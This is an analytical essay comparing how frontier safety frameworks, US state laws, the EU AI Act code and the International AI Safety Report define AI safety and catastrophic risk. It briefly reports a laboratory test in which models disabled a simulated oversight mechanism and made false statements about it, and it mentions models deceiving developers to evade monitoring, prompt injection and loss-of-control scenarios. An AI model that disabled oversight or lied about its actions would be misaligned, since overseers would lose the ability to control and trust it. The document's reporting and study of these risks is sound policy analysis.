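Most of the documents that confine AI safety to catastrophes come from the companies that build the most capable models and from the legislatures that regulate them. In September 2023, Anthropic published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research group GovAI, describes these policies as a foundation for the later laws in California, New York and the EU.

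### How a frontier safety framework works

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind first chooses risk domains, such as cyberattacks, where it thinks severe harm is most likely to arise. It then identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause that harm and the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. That set becomes a threshold, or "critical capability level". A model reaches the level for CBRN weapons when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

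In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". It doesn't define either word by a number of deaths or dollars, so outsiders can't tell exactly where its boundary lies.

Before releasing a new frontier model outside the company, staff run "early warning evaluations" on it, although they may skip these for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. They give the model tools and extra computing power because people who misuse it may do the same. They also set an alert threshold a little below the critical level, in case the model crosses that level before the next full assessment. A later version gets another full assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for release. A company that issues many small updates may therefore have few full assessments per release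 without having neglected its testing.

When a model reaches a critical level, the company applies safeguards. Security measures make it harder to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and closing abusers' accounts. Staff also write a "safety case", an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body has to agree before the company releases the model.

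That decision leaves much to judgement. Google DeepMind may accept a risk partly because another company's public model is just as capable and less well protected, reasoning that its own release then adds little danger. So two companies could report that a model had crossed a similar threshold and respond with different amounts of work.

Models do sometimes cross these thresholds or come close. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, though it had not shown that Astra had them. "Critical" is the level above "High" in OpenAI's framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities.

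Anthropic has loosened the link between capability thresholds and its responses to them. According to GovAI, the company promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

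Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework would lower a count of the company's binding commitments. It might raise a count of published safety documents, because it introduced Risk Reports, which the company plans to publish every three to six months.

### The domains that three developers chose

The three companies agree on biological and chemical weapons and on AI that speeds up AI research. They differ on much of the rest.

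| Domain | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, two thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No separate threshold | Under research, not tracked | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| AI that accelerates or automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
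| Models that undermine human control | Yes | Under research, not tracked | Yes, at the lower "tracked" level |
| Manipulation or persuasion | No | Removed in 2025 | Yes, as an exploratory threshold |
| Discrimination, privacy loss | No | No | No |

A company with a blank in this table may still work on the subject. Anthropic says that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and that its usage policy and societal impacts research deal with others. Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to wider responsibility practices. It adds that the framework's safeguards are not reserved for models that could pose severe risks, so the same monitoring team may be stopping both weapons research and ordinary abuse. It would be a mistake to count that whole team under catastrophic risk because the framework mentions its work.

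Persuasion is the clearest example of a change in what a framework covers. In the 2023 beta version of its framework, OpenAI included persuasion among the risk categories it planned to rate before and after applying safeguards. In April 2025, the company dropped the category and moved the subject to other policies, including its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents the revision as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

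The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the five tests that a capability must now pass before OpenAI treats it as relevant. The danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Most social harms would struggle to pass all five. Discrimination is plausible, measurable and perhaps severe in total, but it isn't new, and a court can often order at least a partial remedy.

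By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change a lot. It is also much narrower than misinformation in the everyday sense. For example, a chatbot that misinforms people by confidently giving the wrong election date probably wouldn't count as manipulating them.

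Suppose the invented developer moves 4 of its 160 capability researchers to testing whether models can manipulate voters. If the other 20 people on catastrophic risks count either way, its safety share is 12% with manipulation included and 10% without. If it had followed OpenAI's categories throughout, this share would have fallen from 12% to 10% in April 2025 without anyone changing jobs.

Anthropic has fewer thresholds, but some are very exact. Its higher weapons threshold concerns new agents that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. A model meets the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly come from automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one year, so if models would normally improve ninefold in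 a year by some measure of effective scale, they would instead improve 81-fold.

Those details change often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. The May revision changed the threshold for novel weapons. Anyone counting safety effort over several years should therefore record which version applied when, or use one fixed list of domains for every year.

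### The Seoul commitments and two exceptions

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it would stay below them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds. The commitments are voluntary. They don't list which harms count as severe, so each company had to decide for itself.

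Most signatories chose to cover weapons, cyberattacks and some form of dangerous autonomy. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI and also releases its own models, lists unlawful discrimination at scale as a frontier risk, along with CBRN weapons, cyber offence and persuasion. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, covers harm from ordinary use as well as malicious use. One of its examples is a model whose output leads to an illegally discriminatory result.

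Cohere's choice makes sense because its customers are banks and employers, which are more likely to face a discrimination claim than a chemical-weapons attack. But because Cohere's framework covers bias tests and Anthropic's does not, the work described in a company's frontier safety framework is not a reliable proxy for its catastrophic-risk work. Comparisons of the two companies by the length of their frameworks, or by the grades the Future of Life Institute gives such documents, need to correct for this difference.

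### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws are worded more strictly. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) again sets the minimum at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with CBRN weapons, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evaded control. It doesn't have to be the sole cause, because the law covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will "materially contribute" to the harm. The serious crimes include theft by false pretense, so a model that ran a huge fraud on its own could qualify. The definition excludes harm from information already available elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model caused together with other software if the model's own contribution wasn't material. A lawful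 federal military operation could therefore kill more than 50 people with a frontier model's help and fall outside the definition.

The law has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The legislature passed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set its threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*. Lawmakers then replaced the text, and New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) uses California's figures, three causes and exclusions almost word for word. An incident that killed 75 people would have missed the original casualty threshold but would meet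 the new one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York's duties are not yet binding as of early December 2026.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed in July 2026 and which takes effect on the same day as New York's. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois is the first state to require independent third-party safety audits of frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* dates the audit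 requirement from 1 January 2028. The audits may eventually give people who count developers' safety effort better evidence than companies' own summaries, though presumably only about catastrophic risk.

The threshold for reporting an incident is lower than the one in the definition of catastrophic risk. In both California and New York, a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, even if nobody is hurt, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A count of reported incidents can therefore include events that were neither catastrophes nor near-catastrophes.

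Outsiders won't be able to compile such a tally easily. Both states exempt the incident reports from public-records law. Large developers also send the authorities summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months, and those are confidential too. New York's new AI office must publish anonymised, aggregated information on incidents each year from January 2028. This information could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but probably not which company had them.

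### Systemic risk in the EU sense

The EU AI Act starts with a wider definition. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

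A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns that definition into tasks. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks for every model in scope:

- CBRN weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

This list is nearly limited to catastrophic risks, and it resembles Google DeepMind's domains. The company added its manipulation threshold two months after the code appeared, and the two may be connected.

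Signatories must also look beyond those four for other systemic risks (EU sense) under the Act's broad headings, which range from public health to society as a whole. The chapter gives examples to consider, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment and democratic processes. If a developer finds that one of these meets the definition of systemic risk (EU sense), it must analyse the risk and bring it to an acceptable level, as it would for a biological weapon. If not, the developer can give its reason in writing and do no further work on that risk.

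Under the EU chapter, one developer may carry out a full programme of tests and safeguards against discrimination, while another may write only a paragraph explaining why none is necessary. A table that records only whether developers considered fundamental rights would count both the same.

Companies also keep their own policies separate from the documents they write for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the term's plain meaning, covering dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses California's definition in a separate compliance document. OpenAI signed the EU code, so it has to assess manipulation for the code even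 though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. Someone who looked only at the Preparedness Framework could miss that work.

### A hiring model tested against each text

Suppose employers in the United States and Europe use a frontier model to screen job applications. Over a year it wrongly marks down a million women, who lose an average of $2,000 each in pay, or $2 billion in total. The developer is large enough for every law above to apply to it.

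| Text | Is the case covered? | Clause that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | The list of three causes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | The same list |
| Illinois SB 315 | Almost certainly not | A nearly identical definition |
| Anthropic's policy | No | None of its four thresholds concerns discrimination |
| OpenAI's framework | No | Not a tracked category |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No | Outside its four domains |
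| NVIDIA's framework | Yes | Unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere's framework | Yes | Harm in ordinary use |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Perhaps | Developers must consider fundamental rights, but the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Seoul commitments | Depends on the company | Each signatory sets its own thresholds for severe risk |

Several clauses in California's law count against covering this case, some more strongly than others. Pay that someone never earned is probably not "loss of property", but the law includes intangible property, so a lawyer could argue that it is. A million rejections also don't look like a single incident, though the lawyer could point to one faulty update that caused them all. The list of causes is much harder to argue against, because the model helped nobody build a weapon, committed none of the listed crimes and did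 not evade anyone's control. The exclusion has little to do with the size of the loss. The case would still be excluded if the model had marked down a hundred million women, but it would probably qualify if the model had stolen $2 billion in one incident without human oversight.

OpenAI's framework would also exclude the case because of its size. The company's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and $2 billion is about 1% of $200 billion, the lowest reasonable reading of that phrase.

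The EU answer is less certain. Discrimination against a million people clearly affects fundamental rights, and one model used by thousands of employers could spread the harm widely. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and much simpler software can mark down women too. Companies had trouble with biased hiring tools well before ChatGPT. A developer could reasonably argue that the risk comes from hiring software in general. A regulator could answer that only a highly capable general model would be used by so many employers. The text allows either reading, so anyone counting safety work should record the case as "considered", and count it as safety work only if the developer tested for this discrimination.

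### The laws that do cover it

Other laws still cover discrimination by the hiring model when a frontier law leaves it out. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids sex discrimination in employment, including neutral-looking practices that exclude far more women than men and aren't necessary for the job. California's civil-rights regulations have addressed automated employment decisions since October 2025. Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on job applicants. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year.

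The separation of catastrophic risk from other AI harms is fairly deliberate. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* contrasts SB 315 with the more typical AI bill about bias or consumer disclosure. California's SB 53 overrides only local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so it does not stop a Californian city from regulating biased hiring software.

In the EU, equality law already forbids sex discrimination in hiring, whatever technology the employer uses. The AI Act also classes recruitment systems as "high-risk", which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so the start date may have changed.

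These rules mostly apply to employers or firms that sell hiring products, and only sometimes to the company that trained the underlying model. This division of responsibility is shifting slightly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed against a software vendor on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. If courts extend that reasoning to model developers, those companies will have a stronger reason to test for hiring bias and keep records. For now, evidence of bias work is more likely to appear in an employer's bias audit or a vendor's product documents than in a frontier safety framework. A search limited to frameworks would find almost no bias work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, regardless of how much those companies do.

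## The three risk categories of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, groups risks by how the harm comes about, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Each category can include small harms as well as very large ones, whereas California's lawmakers and the companies that write frontier safety frameworks start from a list of severe harms.

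### Who writes the Report, and what authority it has

The countries that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the second edition came out on 3 February 2026, a few weeks before governments met in New Delhi.

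Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and is ultimately responsible for the text. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the 2026 edition, with a team of more than 30. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. An advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then commented on a full draft. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products and safety practices the Report discusses. The writers decided which comments to accept.

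Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). China had a nominee for both editions. The United States had one in 2025, from its Department of Commerce, but is not on the 2026 list. Most frontier developers are American, so it would be a mistake to cite the 2026 edition as one their own government helped review.

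The governments on the panel have not adopted the Report as policy. Panel members gave only technical feedback, and according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government, any contributor or Bengio. The Report makes no policy recommendations and has no legal force. Its categories are a widely reviewed way to sort safety work, but no company has to use them.

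### The eight entries

Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as cases in which "actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm". Malfunctions are cases in which AI systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". Systemic risks "arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy". The report's 2026 edition has eight entries under these headings. It draws on evidence published before December 2025, so its figures for what models can do are now about a year old and probably too low.

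Malicious use has four entries:

- **AI-generated content and criminal activity.** This entry covers scams with cloned voices, blackmail and sexual deepfakes. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.
- **Influence and manipulation.** In an experiment with 1,242 people, talking to an AI system moved their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points. Talking to another person moved them by 9 points. Evidence from outside the laboratory is much thinner.
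- **Cyberattacks.** In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software.
- **Biological and chemical risks.** OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols in virology. This was a test of knowledge. Some experts argue that a novice would still struggle to get the equipment and materials for a weapon and to carry out the procedures.

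The malfunctions category has two entries. The one on reliability covers invented facts, faulty code and bad advice. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

In a laboratory test relevant to loss of control, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. The instruction encouraged this behaviour, so the test shows that models could do it but is weak evidence of how often they would in ordinary use. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but found that these capabilities were improving.

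The systemic risks category also has two entries, labour markets and human autonomy. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment, but other studies found that employment had fallen among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. The autonomy entry covers people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them. In one clinical study, doctors who had worked with AI support for three months were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

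### Cause and severity

The three categories divide risks by cause, which Bengio and colleagues call "mechanisms of harm", rather than by severity. Malicious use includes both a voice-cloning scam that costs someone $500 and an attack with an engineered virus. Malfunctions include a chatbot getting a drug dose wrong, and may include an AI system escaping all human control. Bengio and colleagues add that including a risk doesn't mean it is likely or severe, or that governments need to act on it.

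The scheme therefore works with either a definition of AI safety that includes a wide range of harms or one limited to catastrophic risks. Someone using the narrower definition would have to split the first two categories, for example by keeping biological weapons and leaving out most fraud. If a company says only that it works on malicious use, readers can't tell which definition it has in mind.

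The categories also overlap, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They list manipulation under malicious use, but the entry includes companion chatbots that make users dependent without anyone intending harm. They discuss prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database to hijack an AI agent, under both cyberattacks and reliability.

Loss of control is the hardest risk to classify. It could start with a malfunction, but a person could also deliberately direct a system to undermine human control. Both are "active" scenarios. In a "passive" scenario, people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they gradually lose control. Bengio and colleagues discuss similar scenarios partly under human autonomy, which is a systemic risk. Research on passive loss of control could therefore fall into a different category from research on the active kind.

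The Report and the EU AI Act use "systemic risk" to mean different things, as Bengio and colleagues warn in a footnote. The Report uses the term for risks that come from the use of highly capable AI across a whole society, while the Act uses it for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Signatories of the EU code must always assess four risks, none of which is in the Report's systemic category. By the Report's definitions, CBRN weapons, cyber offence and harmful manipulation are malicious use, and loss of control is a malfunction. A company that says it has "assessed systemic risks" may therefore have tested its model for nerve-agent risks or studied the job market, depending on whose definition it follows.

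### From thirteen entries to eight

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) used the same three categories but had thirteen entries. The table matches these entries with those in the 2026 edition.

| Category | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
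| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunctions | Bias | No entry |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
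| Systemic risks | Global AI research and development divide | No entry |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | No entry |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | No entry |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | No entry |
| Systemic risks | Risks of copyright infringement | No entry |
| Systemic risks | No entry | Risks to human autonomy |

All four entries on malicious use remained, with new titles. The entry on bias was removed from malfunctions, and five of the six entries on systemic risks were replaced by a single new one. Going by the page numbers in the 2025 table of contents, the six dropped entries took up about 38 of the 87 pages on individual risks. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already covered most of them, namely the research divide, market concentration, energy use, privacy and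 copyright.

The dropped entries dealt with substantial problems. Bengio reported that general-purpose systems often display biases about race, gender, age, disability and political opinion, which can lead to discrimination. The entry on market concentration included the danger that hospitals or banks might all rely on a few models, so one bug could disrupt many of them at once. The evidence on privacy was weaker. Sensitive data could leak from a model, but researchers had not found widespread privacy violations linked to general-purpose AI.

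The 2026 edition is narrower but still covers harms short of catastrophe, including fraud, sexual deepfakes, bad medical advice and lost jobs. Its new entry on autonomy is about social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Most of its entries concern harms that a definition of AI safety focused on catastrophic risk would leave out.

### The "emerging risks" explanation

Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", but they don't say who asked for the change. They support the new focus on "emerging risks" by citing the Bletchley Declaration's passage on frontier safety risks.

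The International AI Safety Report gives two reasons for its scope. First, policymakers who act early may choose measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave society unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and think it is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest, so a careful review is most useful there. Second, they wanted to complement other assessments, especially that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

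The first reason explains only part of the change. In 2025 Bengio listed scams, sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations as already well-established harms. If the aim was to concentrate on poorly understood risks, all of these were candidates for removal, but the report removed only the entries for bias and privacy and kept those for scams, sexual imagery and unreliability. "Emerging" therefore can't simply mean "not yet proven", and Bengio and colleagues themselves say there is now robust evidence of harms from AI-generated media.

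A link to frontier capabilities explains the list somewhat better. More capable models make more convincing fakes, whereas a fairly weak model can be biased. But the environmental entry was dropped even though the largest models use the most energy to train. The wish to leave some subjects to the UN panel probably explains the list as a whole better.

There is no public evidence that the UK AI Security Institute influenced the change, though it shares the Report's secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and had excluded bias from its own remit a year before the 2026 edition. The Report's independent writers had full discretion over its content.

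### Where the dropped subjects went

All six subjects still come up in the 2026 edition, mostly as examples or background:

| Subject | How it appears in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Bias | Biased medical information, as an example of unreliable output |
| Privacy | An AI agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool |
| Environment | Electricity supply, as a possible limit on training larger models |
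| Copyright | Unlicensed training data, as something that company secrecy can conceal |
| Market concentration | Reliance on a few models, as a difficulty for managing risk |
| Research divide | Unequal economic gains between rich and poor countries, under labour markets |

The treatment of energy shows how much the emphasis has changed. Bengio and colleagues cite a projection that AI computation worldwide would need about as much electricity as Austria or Finland by 2026. The 2025 edition treated growing energy use as an environmental harm, while the 2026 edition considers whether there will be enough power for AI to keep improving.

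Privacy has in effect changed category between editions. The International AI Safety Report placed it under systemic risks in 2025, although its examples included accidental leaks and people using AI to infer someone's secrets. Sorted by cause, the leaks look like malfunctions and the inference looks like malicious use. The 2026 edition puts its private-image example under malfunctions. Anyone who sorts privacy work by the Report's categories needs to say which edition they followed.

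The UN panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five months after the Report's scope narrowed. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the preliminary report covers seven domains, including environmental implications, economic implications, and "human rights, information and democracy". None of the seven titles mentions bias, privacy or copyright, though bias and privacy would fit under human rights.

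The UN report and Bengio's International AI Safety Report both cover the economy, security and human autonomy, so it would be too simple to treat the first as the one on social harms and the second as the one on catastrophes. In the press release for the UN report, Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report is still the one to use for a full entry on bias or copyright within its three categories.

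Two shorter "key updates" came out between the editions because, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the field was moving "far too fast" for an annual report. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates them to 15 October and 25 November 2025 in *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025). The October update covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November one covered technical safeguards and risk management. No key update to the 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so that edition's eight entries are probably still the current list.

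## The case for a wide boundary and the case for a narrow one

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of their Report without arguing about what "AI safety" should mean. Philosophers and safety engineers have argued about this, and their definitions range from covering any harm to covering only human extinction. Some of their arguments support a different boundary from the one people use them to defend.

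### The Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a very wide boundary. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems. They set no minimum severity and don't restrict the causes. The Catastrophic Conception, which they oppose, limits the field entirely or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. A boundary focused on catastrophic risk is slightly wider, because it also covers models already on sale that help users with weapons.

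They think many safety researchers profess the Safety Conception but act on the Catastrophic one. They call the first a manifest concept, which researchers believe they are applying, and the second an operative concept, which researchers actually use to decide particular cases. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defined the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but added that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or could permanently ruin its prospects.

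Most of their evidence consists of definitions and mission statements like this one. These show what people profess better than they show which projects people fund or publish, so the claim about researchers' conduct is plausible but thinly supported. The distinction is still useful for counting, because the introduction to a company's safety report may express its manifest concept, while the list of tests it ran is better evidence of the operative one.

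Harding and Kirk-Giannini base their case on which concept of AI safety would be best to have, not on what the term already means. They want the concept to explain why typical safety projects belong to one field and to help reduce the harm that AI causes.

Supporters of a wide boundary say it explains the field better. They point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that its methods mostly don't depend on the size of the harm. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A definition tied to future catastrophes would leave out much of this research, or include it only when the researchers promised some benefit for future systems. Two similar experiments could then be classified differently because only one team mentioned future systems.

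To compare how well the two definitions reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community organised around each. Under the Safety Conception, the wide definition, people choose projects purely by how much harm they expect to prevent. Under the Catastrophic Conception, projects on present or smaller harms lose out automatically, however effective they are. They conclude that the community with the wide definition would prevent more harm. Work on catastrophes would still come first in that community if it did more good, though they suspect it wouldn't.

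This comparison is too favourable to the wide definition, because it assumes a community that judges projects well. Funders may prefer projects that address easily measured harms. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote the researcher Jason Matheny on why societies may neglect extinction: people struggle with very small probabilities and very large numbers, policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration, and no individual gains noticeably from paying to reduce the risk. If he is right, a field reserved for work on catastrophes might prevent more harm than an open one, even though it would turn away some good projects.

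Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Merging the teams might help the researchers, but it would make safety effort harder for outsiders to count, because a merged team could report a single headcount for its work on bias and weapons.

### Harm beyond physical injury

Safety engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power have traditionally tried to prevent physical harm to people, property and the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding psychological harm to these, defined as emotional or mental suffering or distress. It cites a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, in which chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of test prompts.

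Their threshold for psychological harm is low enough to include frustration. But engineers call a system unsafe only when its risk of harm is unacceptable, given both likelihood and severity, so not every frustrating chatbot is unsafe.

Fearnley and colleagues exclude what they call systemic harms from AI safety and assign them to "ethical AI", a larger category that contains safe AI. These harms affect whole communities or social structures, and include discrimination, misinformation and damage to democracy. Politics, culture and the economy shape them over long periods, so engineers can't identify them just by testing a model's outputs.

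The difficulty is serious for damage to democracy but much smaller for bias. Comparing a chatbot's answers about people of different ethnic backgrounds measures unequal treatment, though not its long-run effect on society.

Excluding bias but including distress would also leave some discrimination inside the boundary. Fearnley and colleagues suppose that faulty AI systems psychologically harmed people whom the police wrongly arrested. If a face-recognition system makes such errors more often for one ethnic group, anyone counting safety work by their boundary would have to decide whether to include the fix because it reduces distress or exclude it because it addresses bias.

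### How smaller harms could add up

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that social harms can themselves lead to catastrophe. If so, the wide and narrow boundaries are closer than they look. In the usual "decisive" account, a system far more capable than people pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival and causes a sudden catastrophe. In her "accumulative" account, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

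Her illustrative scenario is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, disinformation worsens the riots that follow, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Societies might have managed any one of these problems alone, but each makes the others worse.

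Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interactions, and answers that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. She gives no probability for the scenario and leaves simulations to future work, so she describes a possible route to catastrophe without showing that it is likely.

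The argument only partly supports a harm-inclusive boundary. The collapse in her scenario starts with a cyberattack so large that a narrow count would already include work to prevent it, and the scenario's security threats include engineered pathogens. Her argument adds work on misinformation, surveillance and economic disruption where these are severe enough to weaken institutions. She notes that not all social risks have existential implications, so someone could accept her argument and still leave out a project to fix one company's biased hiring tool.

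### Extinction and expected harm

People who defend a narrow boundary often begin with extinction. After most disasters, survivors can compensate the victims and change the rules. Engineers made cars and aircraft safer partly by studying crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as "the point where we failed". Extinction would also harm everyone alive, including people who never used AI, and prevent all the lives that might have followed.

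This argument supports a much narrower boundary than the ones in most catastrophic-risk frameworks. An event that met California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries would be terrible, but humanity would recover and almost everyone would be unharmed. Critch and Krueger use the stricter boundary, focusing on extinction rather than global catastrophes in general because it is more concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. They call their subject "existential safety" rather than narrowing the meaning of "safety" itself. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would still object, since they oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name.

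How much priority extinction deserves depends partly on its expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. In Kasirzadeh's example, if a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving incorrect medical advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

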